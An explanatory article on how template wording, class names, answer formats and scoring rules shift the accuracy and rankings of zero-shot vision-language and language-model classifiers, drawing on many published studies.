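# How Prompt Wording Affects Zero-Shot Classifiers and the Validity of Their Evaluation

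## What is a zero-shot classifier, and where does the prompt enter the measurement?

A zero-shot classifier is a model that assigns inputs to classes described only in words, without training on labelled examples of the task. An ordinary image classifier learns to recognise cats from many photographs labelled "cat", whereas a zero-shot classifier receives only the word "cat", usually inside a short phrase, and matches that phrase to the picture using its earlier, more general training. Similarly, a language model can sort product reviews into positive and negative ones given only a description of the two classes.

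Zero-shot classifiers are attractive because nobody has to pay for labels. The best-known image model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training), which OpenAI released in 2021. According to OpenAI's *CLIP* code page, it matched the original ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark of photographs, without using the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet50 learned from.

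The prompt is the whole text given to the model for one classification. It normally contains a template, which is fixed wording such as "a photo of a {class}", and a class name, which is the word or phrase that fills the gap. The label set is the full list of classes the model must choose from. The model has no examples to learn from, so the prompt is its only description of the task. An accuracy figure for a zero-shot classifier therefore describes a particular model used with a particular prompt.

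### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in space. OpenAI trained the two encoders on 400 million captioned images from the web. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) explains that training increased the cosine similarity between an image and its true caption and decreased it between mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Models trained this way to embed images and texts in one space are called contrastive image-text models.

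Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, turned this matching ability into a classifier. The procedure has five steps:

1. Put each class name into the template. With the classes cat and dog, "a photo of a {class}" becomes "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog".
2. Run each phrase through the text encoder and scale the resulting arrow to length one.
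3. Run the image through the image encoder and scale its arrow to length one as well.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image and each phrase.
5. Multiply the similarities by a fixed scale and apply a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares adding up to one.

In symbols, let $z$ be the unit-length embedding of the image, $w_k$ the unit-length embedding of the phrase for class $k$, and $s$ the scale. The probability of class $k$ is

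$$p(k \mid \text{image}) = \frac{\exp(s\, w_k \cdot z)}{\sum_j \exp(s\, w_j \cdot z)}$$

where $w_k \cdot z$ is the cosine similarity, since both arrows have length one. The predicted class is the one with the largest share. Training sets the scale, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and OpenAI's published code multiplies by 100. The scale has no influence on which class wins. It only governs how lopsided the probabilities look.

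The formula can also be read as an ordinary linear classifier, which multiplies a row of weights $w_k$ for each class by the image's features $z$. The text encoder produces these weights, whereas supervised learning would get them from labelled examples. Radford and colleagues therefore describe the text encoder as a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. They compute the weights once per dataset and reuse them for every image.

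On this reading, a new prompt makes a new classifier. An example on OpenAI's code page uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and a version of CLIP whose embeddings have 512 entries. The text encoder therefore produces 100 × 512 = 51,200 weights. If one word of the template changes, the text encoder recomputes all 51,200, while the image encoder and the pictures stay the same.

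Even OpenAI's own wordings differ slightly. The default template in the paper ends with a full stop, which the CIFAR-100 example omits. The example also uses the dataset's class names unedited, so one prompt is "a photo of a sweet_pepper". The template is partly there to give the text encoder context that a class name alone lacks. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet contains two kinds of "crane", the bird and the machine, and that "boxer" in a collection of pet photographs means a breed of dog.

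### One image under two templates

A toy example in two dimensions shows how a template can change the classifier's answer. Each embedding is an arrow of length one, so its angle describes it completely. The image's embedding is at 40 degrees. Templates A and B mean the same to a human reader, but the text encoder places their phrases at slightly different angles.

| | "cat" phrase | "dog" phrase | Cosine with "cat" | Cosine with "dog" | Predicted class | Probability at scale 100 |
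|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 20° | 65° | 0.940 | 0.906 | cat | about 97% |
| Template B | 10° | 60° | 0.866 | 0.940 | dog | over 99% |

The image lies at 40 degrees. Under template A it is 20 degrees from "cat" and 25 from "dog", so it is classified as a cat. Under template B it is 30 degrees from "cat" and 20 from "dog", so it is classified as a dog. The border between the classes is halfway between the two phrases, at 42.5 degrees for A and 35 degrees for B, and any image between those angles also changes from cat to dog. The change in accuracy on a whole test set depends on how many cats and how many dogs lie in that range.

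The scale of 100 makes the probabilities high even when the cosines are close. Under template A, the cosines differ by only 0.034, yet "cat" comes out nearly certain. With a scale of 1, the same difference would put "cat" at 51%.

Real CLIP similarities are lower than these and closer together. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine between an image and a caption, and the values generally ranged from about 0 to about 0.4. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports scores for four widely used datasets of captioned images, using CLIP's scale, which multiplies the cosine by 100. The scores cluster around 30, with a mean of 30.48 for COCO. Even matching captions and images in these datasets therefore have a cosine of only about 0.30, or an angle of about 72 degrees.

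A small difference in cosine similarity can produce a large difference in probability between two classes. In the CIFAR-100 example, the output is 65.31% for "snake" and 12.29% for "turtle". The ratio of these probabilities is 5.3, and its natural logarithm is 1.67. Dividing by 100 to undo the softmax scaling gives a difference in cosine similarity of only 0.017. A rewording that lowered the similarity for "snake" by 0.01 and raised the one for "turtle" by the same amount would change the answer from "snake" to "turtle".

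### How a language model classifies a text

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An evaluator can use the model as a classifier by comparing the probabilities of candidate answers, or by letting it write an answer and searching that answer for a class name. Both methods can also be used with generative vision-language models, which take images as input and answer in text.

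Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the arithmetic of comparing candidates. They maintain lm-eval, a widely used software library for testing language models. For a prompt $x$ and a candidate answer $y$ made up of the tokens $y_0, \dots, y_{m-1}$, the log-probability of the answer is the sum over its tokens:

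$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The candidate with the highest total log-probability wins. Each extra token adds another negative number, so the sum tends to favour short answers. Suppose "bad" is one token with a log-probability of −2.0, and "very good" is two tokens at −1.2 each. The totals are −2.0 and −2.4, so "bad" wins. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives −2.0 and −1.2, so "very good" wins. Other options are to divide by length in bytes, or to subtract the log-probability the answer would have without the question, which removes the advantage of phrases that are common anyway. All of these methods are in use, and papers often don't report which one produced their results.

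One way to avoid the length problem is to give every class a single letter. Aarab (2026) did this in *BTZSC*, a benchmark of 22 English datasets for zero-shot text classification, and published the prompt. It opens with "You are a text classifier" and instructions to choose the single best option and reply with exactly one letter, adding no words, punctuation or explanation. The text to classify comes next, followed by the options, each with its letter and a full sentence. For Amazon reviews, the sentence template is "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is {label}", where the label is "positive" or "negative". The prompt ends with "Answer: The correct option is letter", so that the natural next token is one of the letters.

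Aarab's program then applies a softmax to the model's raw scores for the option letters, ignoring all other tokens. It picks the class with the largest share, as in CLIP. It always returns a class, even if the model gave most of its probability to a token that was not one of the options.

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026), a comparison of reasoning methods for text classification, has the models write out their answers. The prompt contains the text, the list of candidate labels, an instruction to return exactly one of them, and the required reply format, "Answer:" followed by the label. A program then searches the reply for the label, but it can fail to recognise the right class if the model expresses it in other words. Biderman and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty of evaluating language models, because many different sentences can express the same answer and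 the best tools for detecting this are the models under test.

Evaluators cannot always choose between the methods. Biderman and colleagues note that many companies offer their models through interfaces that hide the log-probabilities. Evaluators must then rely on generated answers, which adds variation from formatting and answer extraction. Neither method uses everything the model computes. *Beyond the Next Token* (2025) points out that comparing next-token probabilities uses only one position in the text, while a generated answer is one of many continuations the model could have produced.

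### What the evaluator decides

A model's score depends on five choices. The table shows how OpenAI made them in the CIFAR-100 example and how Aarab made them for Amazon reviews.

| Choice | OpenAI, CIFAR-100 pictures | Aarab, Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Template | "a photo of a {c}" | A sentence about the review's overall sentiment, inside a longer set of instructions |
| Class names | The dataset's own 100 strings | "positive" and "negative" |
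| Label set | All 100 classes | Both classes |
| Answer format | None, since CLIP outputs only similarities | One option letter |
| Scoring rule | Highest scaled cosine similarity | Highest next-token score among the option letters |

An evaluator can also combine several prompts for the same task into a prompt ensemble, by averaging their embeddings or answers.

The choices interact differently in the two kinds of model. CLIP embeds each phrase separately, so renaming "dog" as "puppy" doesn't change the embedding for "cat". Adding a class can change which class a picture is assigned to, but not the picture's similarity to the existing classes. Aarab's prompt lists all the options in one text that the model processes as a whole, so renaming one class changes the context in which the model scores every other class. Adding classes also changes the prompt. One of the datasets, Banking77, has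 77 classes of customer questions to a bank, which is more than the 52 upper- and lower-case letters. The scheme therefore has to use other characters for some classes, although the instruction still calls for a letter.

Changing only the answer format can shift accuracy by several percentage points. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven open-weight language models on five datasets with 3 to 151 labels each. When they replaced the written-out labels with single-token identifiers, accuracy fell by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Guo and colleagues also compared direct answers with answers given after the instruction "Let's think step by step". For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the instruction raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.9% on news topics but lowered it from 86.3% to 84.7% on questions sorted by the type of answer they call for.

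Benchmark builders usually handle this by holding the wording constant. Aarab took the label sentences from earlier work and used the same ones for every model, without tuning them for any. The comparison is fair in the sense that no model gets special treatment. The best model in the benchmark, a reranker (a model built to sort search results by relevance), scored 0.72 on average and the best language model 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both scores come from one set of label sentences, so they don't show whether another set would have widened or closed the gap.

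### Reliability and validity

The terms reliability and validity, from psychological testing, help distinguish the problems that can arise. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements agree. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claims people base on it.

A score can be reliable in one sense but not in another. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluations of systems that people use together with AI, lists stability over time, agreement between different versions of an evaluation, and consistency among its parts. Guo and colleagues ran each of their set-ups five times because the models picked their words partly at random. GPT-4o-mini's direct answers on the news topics had a standard deviation of only 0.34 percentage points across the runs. This is good evidence that the score is stable under repetition, but it doesn't show whether different versions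 would agree, since all five runs used the same prompt. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which applies the methods of psychological testing to AI models, calls for similar results both from repeated runs and from paraphrases of the prompt.

The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl formalised construct validity, which concerns whether a test captures the quality it is supposed to capture. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), research that directly assesses the validity of AI benchmarks remains limited. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models to judge other models' output, links reliability to random error, which scatters repeated measurements, and validity to systematic error, which pushes them all in the same direction.

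For example, suppose the letter format lowers a certain model's score by five points every time, in line with the average drop that Cook and Song measured. An evaluator who repeats the test a hundred times with letters will get a hundred similar scores. Those scores are a sound measure of how well the model handles this prompt, but they understate by five points how well it can tell positive reviews from negative ones, and repeating the test will not reveal the error.

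Rewording raises a harder problem because two prompts may not measure the same thing. In CLIP, a new prompt makes a new classifier, so templates A and B in the toy example belong to two different classifiers, and each answer is correct for its own classifier. Whether their disagreement counts as error depends on the estimand, the exact quantity that the measurement should estimate. A company that will run CLIP only with template B has no use for the answer under template A. But for someone who wants to publish a figure for how well CLIP tells cats from dogs, the two answers are conflicting measurements of one quantity.

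## How much does wording change the accuracy of vision-language models?

In the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford and colleagues found that replacing the bare class name with the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. They also wrote templates to suit particular datasets and combined templates into ensembles, using 80 for ImageNet. Together, these two techniques raised accuracy by an average of almost 5 points over the bare class name across 36 datasets. They compared this to the gain from using four times as much computing power on the model.

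This is a gain over a weak starting point, since the goal was to find prompts that worked well. It doesn't show how much accuracy can differ between two sensible prompts. It also mixes different kinds of change. Compared with the bare class name, "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet." adds the fact that every picture shows a pet, and "a satellite photo of a {label}." adds where the camera was.

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's answers or scores when an evaluator rewords the prompt but means to keep the task the same. Replacing "photo" with "image" is one such rewording, but adding "a type of pet" gives the model new information. Describing sitting as "seated on a chair" changes the task, because people also sit on grass. Many studies report all of these changes together, so the differences in scores are hard to interpret without reading the prompts.

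### Class names and templates

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, measured the effects of the template and the class names separately on ImageNet. Most of their tests used SigLIP 2, a contrastive image-text model that Google released in 2025. Without a template, accuracy was 81.08% with ImageNet's original class names, which come from the WordNet dictionary, and 83.48% with OpenAI's edited names for the same 1,000 classes. Both tests used the same images and correct answers, but the edited names are less ambiguous, so they give the model slightly more information.

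They then kept the class names the same, using a revised version of OpenAI's list, and changed the template. The last column of the table compares SigLIP 2 with OpenCLIP, an openly published model of the same type.

| Template | SigLIP 2 accuracy (%) | Lead over OpenCLIP (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "itap of a {class}" | 84.53 | +0.58 |
| "a bad photo of the {class}" | 83.97 | +0.70 |
| Bare class name | 83.38 | +0.34 |
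| "a photo of the large {class}" | 82.32 | −0.84 |
| "a photo of the small {class}" | 81.75 | −1.40 |
| "art of the {class}" | 81.35 | +0.19 |
| "a {class} in a video game" | 80.01 | −2.71 |
| "a origami {class}" | 79.94 | −0.42 |
| Average of all eight embeddings | 85.09 | +0.53 |

The best and worst single templates are 4.6 points apart, but the three lowest-scoring ones wrongly describe most ImageNet pictures, which are ordinary photographs. The bare class name, "itap of a" (internet shorthand for "I took a picture of a") and "a bad photo of the" add no information about the object beyond its class, and their scores are within 1.2 points of each other. That is close to the 1.3 points that Radford and colleagues measured for a much older model.

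Overall accuracy understates how many individual answers change between templates, because switching templates corrects some answers and makes others wrong. Volkov and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the best template for each picture, which gave an accuracy of 91.96%. This is 7.4 points above the best single template, "itap of a", so about 7 pictures in 100 are wrong under that template but right under at least one other.

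The best template for a class can also be a strange one. For "polecat", the origami template reached 84% accuracy and the next best reached 52%, although ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats. Only 32% of the pictures labelled "polecat" are labelled correctly, so when a model scores 84%, its predictions must match many of the wrong labels. The high score is therefore no evidence that the template helps the model recognise polecats.

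The effect of a template also depends on the dataset. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Variants of Prompts for Vision-Language Models*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 templates for CLIP and sorted them by six kinds of variation, such as the presence of an article, the use of "photo" or a synonym, and the tense of the verb. Each kind has two or three groups of templates. Their robustness score is the gap between the best group and the mean of the other groups, as a share of the best group's accuracy:

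$$\text{PRS} = \frac{S_{\text{best}} - \bar{S}_{\text{others}}}{S_{\text{best}}} \times 100\%$$

If templates with "photo" scored 50% and those with synonyms scored 40%, the result would be 20%. A lower value means less sensitivity.

Averaged over the six kinds of change, CLIP's accuracy gap was 2.3% on ImageNet, between 2.4% and 4.6% on nine other datasets, and 13.6% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes. Two plain rewordings produced gaps on EuroSAT of 6.8% (adding or removing an article) and 22.7% (replacing "photo" with another word). Radford and colleagues had already found CLIP weak on EuroSAT, so a small gap on ImageNet is poor evidence that a model will be stable on unfamiliar pictures. The gap between the best and worst single templates may be wider still, since these figures compare whole groups of templates.

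### When more detail lowers accuracy

Tang and Jacob (2025), in *Language as a Label*, tested whether a fuller description always improves accuracy, using 285 photographs of people who were sitting, standing, or walking or running. They wrote one prompt per class at each of three levels of detail and left everything else the same.

| Level of detail | Example for sitting | MetaCLIP 2 | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
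|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | "a photo of a person sitting" | 68.8% | 71.2% | 36.5% |
| Action cue | "a person seated on a chair" | 55.1% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| Body geometry | "hips and knees bent at right angles" | 56.5% | 62.8% | 31.2% |

All three models were most accurate with the plainest prompt. The action cue lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by 18.6 points and MetaCLIP 2's by 13.7. SigLIP's accuracy was always close to the 33% expected from guessing. When the models only had to tell sitting from walking or running, the action cue lowered MetaCLIP 2's accuracy from 93.8% to 75.1%, but OpenCLIP's only from 90.7% to 85.0%.

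Tang and Jacob call this "prompt overfitting", but the longer prompts also describe narrower classes. "Seated on a chair" excludes someone sitting on the floor, and "mid-stride with one foot off the ground" excludes a walker with both feet down. The drop therefore reflects both the added detail and a change in the task. Each class also has only one prompt at each level of detail, so the effect of detail can't be separated from the effect of the particular words.

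In a similar test with a generative vision-language model, *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025) reports that adding class descriptions to the prompt brought no meaningful gain on a dataset of traffic signs. The descriptions also made the prompt much longer because the dataset has many classes.

### Generative vision-language models

Evaluators can vary more in prompts for generative models, because these can contain instructions as well as class descriptions. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) gave such models six tests written for children aged 5 to 12, and tried many prompts before choosing one. In the matrix-reasoning test, the model sees a three-by-three grid of pictures with one missing and chooses among four candidates to fill the gap.

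InternVL 2B, a small open model, scored 38.0% with the baseline prompt. A structured layout with hints raised this to 41.8%, while a message telling the model to act as an expert lowered it to 17.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But the larger InternVL 8B rose from 44.3% to 57.0% with both the expert message and the structured layout. If the test had 79 items, as the percentages suggest, the smaller model got three more answers right with the structured layout and hints, which could easily be chance, and sixteen fewer with the expert message.

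Most of these changes do more than reword the prompt. Hints add information, and an instruction to reason step by step changes what the model does before it answers. When given that instruction, the smallest models often reached the length limit before they gave an answer that the scoring program could read. Qwen 0.8B's accuracy on vocabulary fell from 71.8% to 48.2% for this reason.

Changing the required answer format alters the task less. Tan and colleagues compared answers given as a single letter with answers in JSON, a structured data format, across five models, six tests and four ways of framing the task. Average accuracy was 46.9% with the letter and 45.7% with JSON. The difference is small, but an average over so many combinations can hide larger shifts in opposite directions.

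Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) ran the broadest of these tests in *Promptception*, using 61 prompts, ten models and three sets of multiple-choice questions about images and videos. They found that minor changes in phrasing and structure changed accuracy by up to 15%. On one of the question sets, the open models' scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 percentage points across repeated runs of the same prompt, so random variation between runs explains very little of the difference. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

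Some of the 61 prompts keep the task the same, such as those that write the options as "(A)" instead of "A." or move the instruction ahead of the question. Another prompt tells the model to act as a careless student who overlooks details and makes frequent mistakes, and it cut the accuracy of the two proprietary models by about half. A model that makes mistakes when told to is following its instructions, so this drop is a poor measure of its sensitivity to wording.

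To reduce the influence of such extremes, Ismithdeen and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest tenth of each model's scores and averaged the rest. For most open models, this average was close to the score with the simplest prompt. On the MMStar questions, LLaVA-OneVision averaged 60.5% and scored 61.5% with the simplest prompt. The smallest InternVL model was an exception, with an average of 43.6% and a simplest-prompt score of 50.0%. GPT-4o's average was usually higher than its simplest-prompt score, and on the MMMU-Pro questions it was 57.8% compared with 53.5%. An evaluator who used only the simplest prompt would have overrated the InternVL model and underrated GPT-4o, relative to their usual performance.

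### Where the spread is small

Several recent tests found that rewording a prompt changed results little when the information in it stayed the same. *MMPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models point out flaws in the material they receive, compared its original prompt with a formal version and a very short one. None of the three contained a hint that the material might have errors. Across three models and 300 samples, the largest shifts in its two measures were 2.7 and 2.9 points, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

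*Indexing Multimodal Language Models for Large-scale Image Retrieval* (2026) separates the effect of wording from the effect of information more directly. The model judges whether a candidate image matches a query image. A prompt suited to the kind of object in the images did better than a generic one, but paraphrasing the suited prompt made little difference. The suited prompt scored 54.4 on a 100-point measure of retrieval quality, and five paraphrases scored close to that, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points (variance 0.585).

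In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026), a benchmark about memes, two prompting strategies for yes-or-no classification gave results within 4 points of each other for every model, and less than 1 point apart for Gemma-27B. *Ultrasound Vision-Language Alignment via Contrastive Learning* (2026) also found only modest differences between a single template and two ways of combining ten templates. The second result is weaker evidence of stability because it doesn't show how much the ten templates differ from one another.

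Most of these were side checks with only a few prompts, which will seldom include the worst one. Rewording a prompt can also change the results even when the meaning stays the same. *PARC* (2025) found that simple rephrasings, such as replacing a question with an instruction, hurt generative models' performance less than changes that altered the expected answer. But long-winded rephrasings were among the most damaging text changes, even though they kept the same answer.

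### Do comparisons between models survive a change of template?

On ImageNet, changing the template moves different models' accuracy up or down together only roughly, so it can change which model scores higher. SigLIP 2 beat OpenCLIP under four of the eight single prompts in the table above and lost under the other four. This was partly due to the dataset's labels. On a cleaned subset with about 73% of the images, OpenCLIP scored higher under every prompt that Volkov and colleagues tried.

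Wording was less likely to change the order of models when the differences in accuracy were larger. The original CLIP was at least 6 points behind every newer model, whether tested with bare WordNet names or with the usual ensemble and OpenAI's names. Among the mid-ranked models, a smaller version of SigLIP 2 trailed RADIOv2.5 by 79.94% to 80.51% with the bare names but led by 84.02% to 83.52% with the ensemble.

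Results from Ismithdeen and colleagues show the same pattern in generative models. With the simplest prompt, InternVL2.5-38B scored 59.3% on MMMU-Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro 58.3% and GPT-4o 53.5%. Averaged over prompts, their scores were 57.9%, 57.0% and 57.8%, which moved GPT-4o from a clear third place to nearly tied for first.

Mahmood, Rueda-Toicen and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper3-CLIP*, found a much larger reversal. They compared their own model with two earlier ones, all three variants of CLIP that embed images and texts in a curved space. Scores on three of the 16 datasets in their benchmark, Food-101, CUB (bird species) and Flowers102, depended heavily on the template. They tested these three with the "official" templates inherited from earlier work, such as "food : {}." and "flowers : {}.", and again with "a photo of a {}." for every model. The other 13 datasets kept their usual prompts.

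| Model | Three datasets, official | Three datasets, photo | All 16, official | All 16, photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyCoCLIP | 33.09% | 35.90% | 44.82% | 45.33% |
| UNCHA | 33.90% | 37.86% | 46.69% | 47.41% |
| Hyper3-CLIP | 3.26% | 42.11% | 40.55% | 47.84% |

With the official templates, Hyper3-CLIP scores only slightly above the 1% or so expected from guessing on the three datasets. With the photo template, it is the best of the three models, which is enough to move it from last place to first on the 16-dataset average. Unlike the official templates, the photo template doesn't mention food, birds or flowers, so the improvement can't come from a more helpful description.

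Mahmood and colleagues published both sets of results, but their main comparison uses the photo template on these datasets, which favours their own model, Hyper3-CLIP. Hyper3-CLIP leads that comparison by only 0.43 points. The results support the claim that it does well with prompts that resemble captions and fails with these terse ones, but they only weakly support ranking it above UNCHA in general.

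Official templates and photo captions at least look like different kinds of text, but Khlaut, Corbière and colleagues (2026), in *Jolia*, saw rankings shift among prompts that all ask the same question. They tested contrastive models on CT scans, using eight pairs of statements that a medical finding is present or absent, such as "there is evidence of [finding]" and "there is no evidence of [finding]", or "[finding] present" and "[finding] not present". They measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random scan with the finding higher than a random scan without it. Guessing gives 50 on a 100-point scale.

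For two of the models, Merlin and Pillar-0, the gap between the best and worst prompt pairs reached 22 to 24 points. For Jolia, which Khlaut and colleagues built, it was at most 4. On one set of abdominal scans, Jolia scored 78.0 and Merlin 77.7 with all eight pairs combined, so the choice of a single pair could easily decide which of the two scored higher.

Letting each model use its best prompt would not make the comparison fair. One competing model, COLIPRI, was trained on statements in the form "[finding]" and "no [finding]", which is also the simplest of the eight prompt pairs. It did slightly better with that pair alone than with all eight combined. Khlaut and colleagues argue that choosing the best prompt for such a model inflates its score because the model was trained on the same wording.

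## How much does wording change the scores and rankings of language models?

Four studies published between October 2023 and January 2024 showed that small changes to a prompt can shift a language model's accuracy by many points. Two of them used few-shot prompts, which contain solved examples of the task before the item to classify. Zero-shot prompts contain no such examples, so these two studies provide only indirect evidence about zero-shot classification.

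### Formatting in few-shot prompts

The largest differences come from few-shot prompts. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting: colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and option numbering. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks (19 multiple-choice and 34 classification), with one or five solved examples. For each task they recorded the spread, the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. Across LLaMA-2 and Falcon, two families of open models, the median spread was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every test of LLaMA-2, and the largest spread for the 13-billion-parameter version was 76 points.

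One task in a separate test of single changes was to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The scoring rule compared only the valid answers, so unreadable replies can't explain the low score. Guessing would have given 25%, so the colons led the model to prefer wrong answers.

The spread depends on how many formats the evaluator tries, because an extra format can widen it but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. When they searched 320 formats, without testing each one in full, the median spread was 17.1 points for the largest LLaMA-2 model and 6.4 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The 17.1 isn't comparable with the 7.5 from ten formats. It also isn't directly comparable with the 6.4, because the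 two models were scored by different rules.

*Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) varied the words around each text and label, as well as the separators. The study tested 21 models on four classification datasets, mostly with two or four solved examples. Given two examples, Falcon 7B averaged 77% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Those runs combined ten templates with three sets of examples, so part of the variation comes from the examples.

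They then tested whether templates that work well for one model also work well for another. For each of 19 models, they ranked 30 templates and took the ten best. They then compared these lists between models by dividing the number of templates on both lists by the number on either list. This ratio exceeded 0.5 for only a few pairs of models on any dataset. Exceeding 0.5 requires at least seven shared templates, while chance alone would give three or four. Good templates therefore carry over between models to a limited extent at best, even within one model family. Sclar and colleagues found much the same for formatting. A format that beat another on one model also beat it on a second model in 56% to 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

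A prompt format that helps one model and hurts another can reverse a comparison between them. Sclar and colleagues compared the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. When one model led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with a different format in 14% of cases. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so random error in the test set explains few of them.

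### Rewording instructions without solved examples

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest early results for prompts without solved examples. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions and kept those that a human annotator judged correct, around 200 per task. These paraphrases and instructions handwritten by other researchers covered 39 tasks from three benchmarks. The main test used 16 open models, and a smaller one added four OpenAI models.

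To measure how far the paraphrases agreed on the order of the models, they used a statistic called Kendall's $W$. Suppose that $m$ templates each rank $n$ models. Add up the ranks that each model receives, and let $S$ be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. $W$ compares $S$ with the value it would have if all the templates agreed:

$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \qquad S_{\max} = \frac{m^2 n (n^2-1)}{12}$$

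$W$ is 1 if every template ranks the models in the same order, and it approaches 0 as the orders become unrelated. For example, if two templates agree on the best of three models but swap the other two, the models' rank totals are 2, 5 and 5. $S$ is then 6 out of a possible 8, so $W$ is 0.75.

On ten simple language tasks from the LMENTRY benchmark, such as writing a word that lacks a certain letter, $W$ was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 classification or multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Hard, it was between 0.63 and 0.87. These tasks are closer to zero-shot classification, and their rankings were more stable. However, Mizrahi and colleagues tested only the 11 largest models on them, and they added an example of the answer format to every prompt, which may have made the rankings more stable.

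In one of the study's most extreme reversals, a model called T0pp ranked first of 11 on a BIG-bench Hard task with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Mizrahi and colleagues picked this pair of paraphrases because it produced the least similar rankings, and a task with 175 paraphrases, the average for the BIG-bench Hard tasks in the study, has about 15,000 pairs to choose from. Each accuracy score also comes from only 100 test items, so the standard error is about 5 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right.

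Changing a single word can raise one model's accuracy and lower a related model's. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the LMENTRY instructions lowered the average accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model in the same family, by 46. In the OpenAI test, one question asked which of two words rhymes with a third. Replacing a comma with a colon raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002 from 8% to 85%. Guessing would give 50%, so at 8% the model was probably writing something other than the two words, or writing one of them in a form that the scoring program rejected. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to such scoring rules.

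A benchmark's original wording can also give a model a higher score than it would typically get with paraphrased instructions. For the OpenAI models, accuracy with the original instructions was higher than the estimated average over all paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. Among the open models, Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its own average on seven of the ten LMENTRY tasks with the original instructions.

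Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, counted how many individual answers change when the prompt does. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and three sizes of Llama 2 the same 11,000 items from 11 tasks, nearly all classification, with 24 variations of the prompt. Adding one space at the end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's answers but only lowered its accuracy from 78.6% to 78.4%. That is a net loss of about 22 correct answers, so nearly all the changes cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Changing the template for SigLIP 2 also changed many more ImageNet answers than the difference in accuracy showed.

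Changing the required output format, for example from a Python list to XML, had a larger effect and altered at least 10% of answers. ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 79.6% across the formats, and that of the largest Llama 2 from 56.2% to 68.8%. Turning the question into a command lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by only 0.3 points but raised that of the smallest Llama 2 by 7.6. The lowest scores in the study came from "jailbreaks", texts that people use to get around a model's safety training. With one of them, ChatGPT scored 6.3%, mainly because it refused to answer. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how the model responds to ordinary rewording.

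### Brittlebench and newer models

Most of the models in these four studies date from 2023 or earlier, and many are small. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Meta, tested whether newer and larger models are still sensitive to wording. It covered GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. Six of its eight benchmarks are multiple-choice (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA). The other two are HumanEval, which tests code writing, and GSM8K, which consists of math word problems.

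They altered the prompts in 15 ways, which fall into four groups:

- **Word-level changes:** typos, missing function words, merged or split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of up to ten spaces at random places.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- **Added material:** a persona, an emotional phrase, or a paraphrase with explanations.
- **Paraphrases:** GPT-4o rewrites the question with other words, with another sentence structure, or freely.

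The typos and paraphrases alter the question itself, whereas Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions around it. Romanou and colleagues say a change preserves the meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to answer it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 examples of the four riskiest word-level changes, and it found only five failures.

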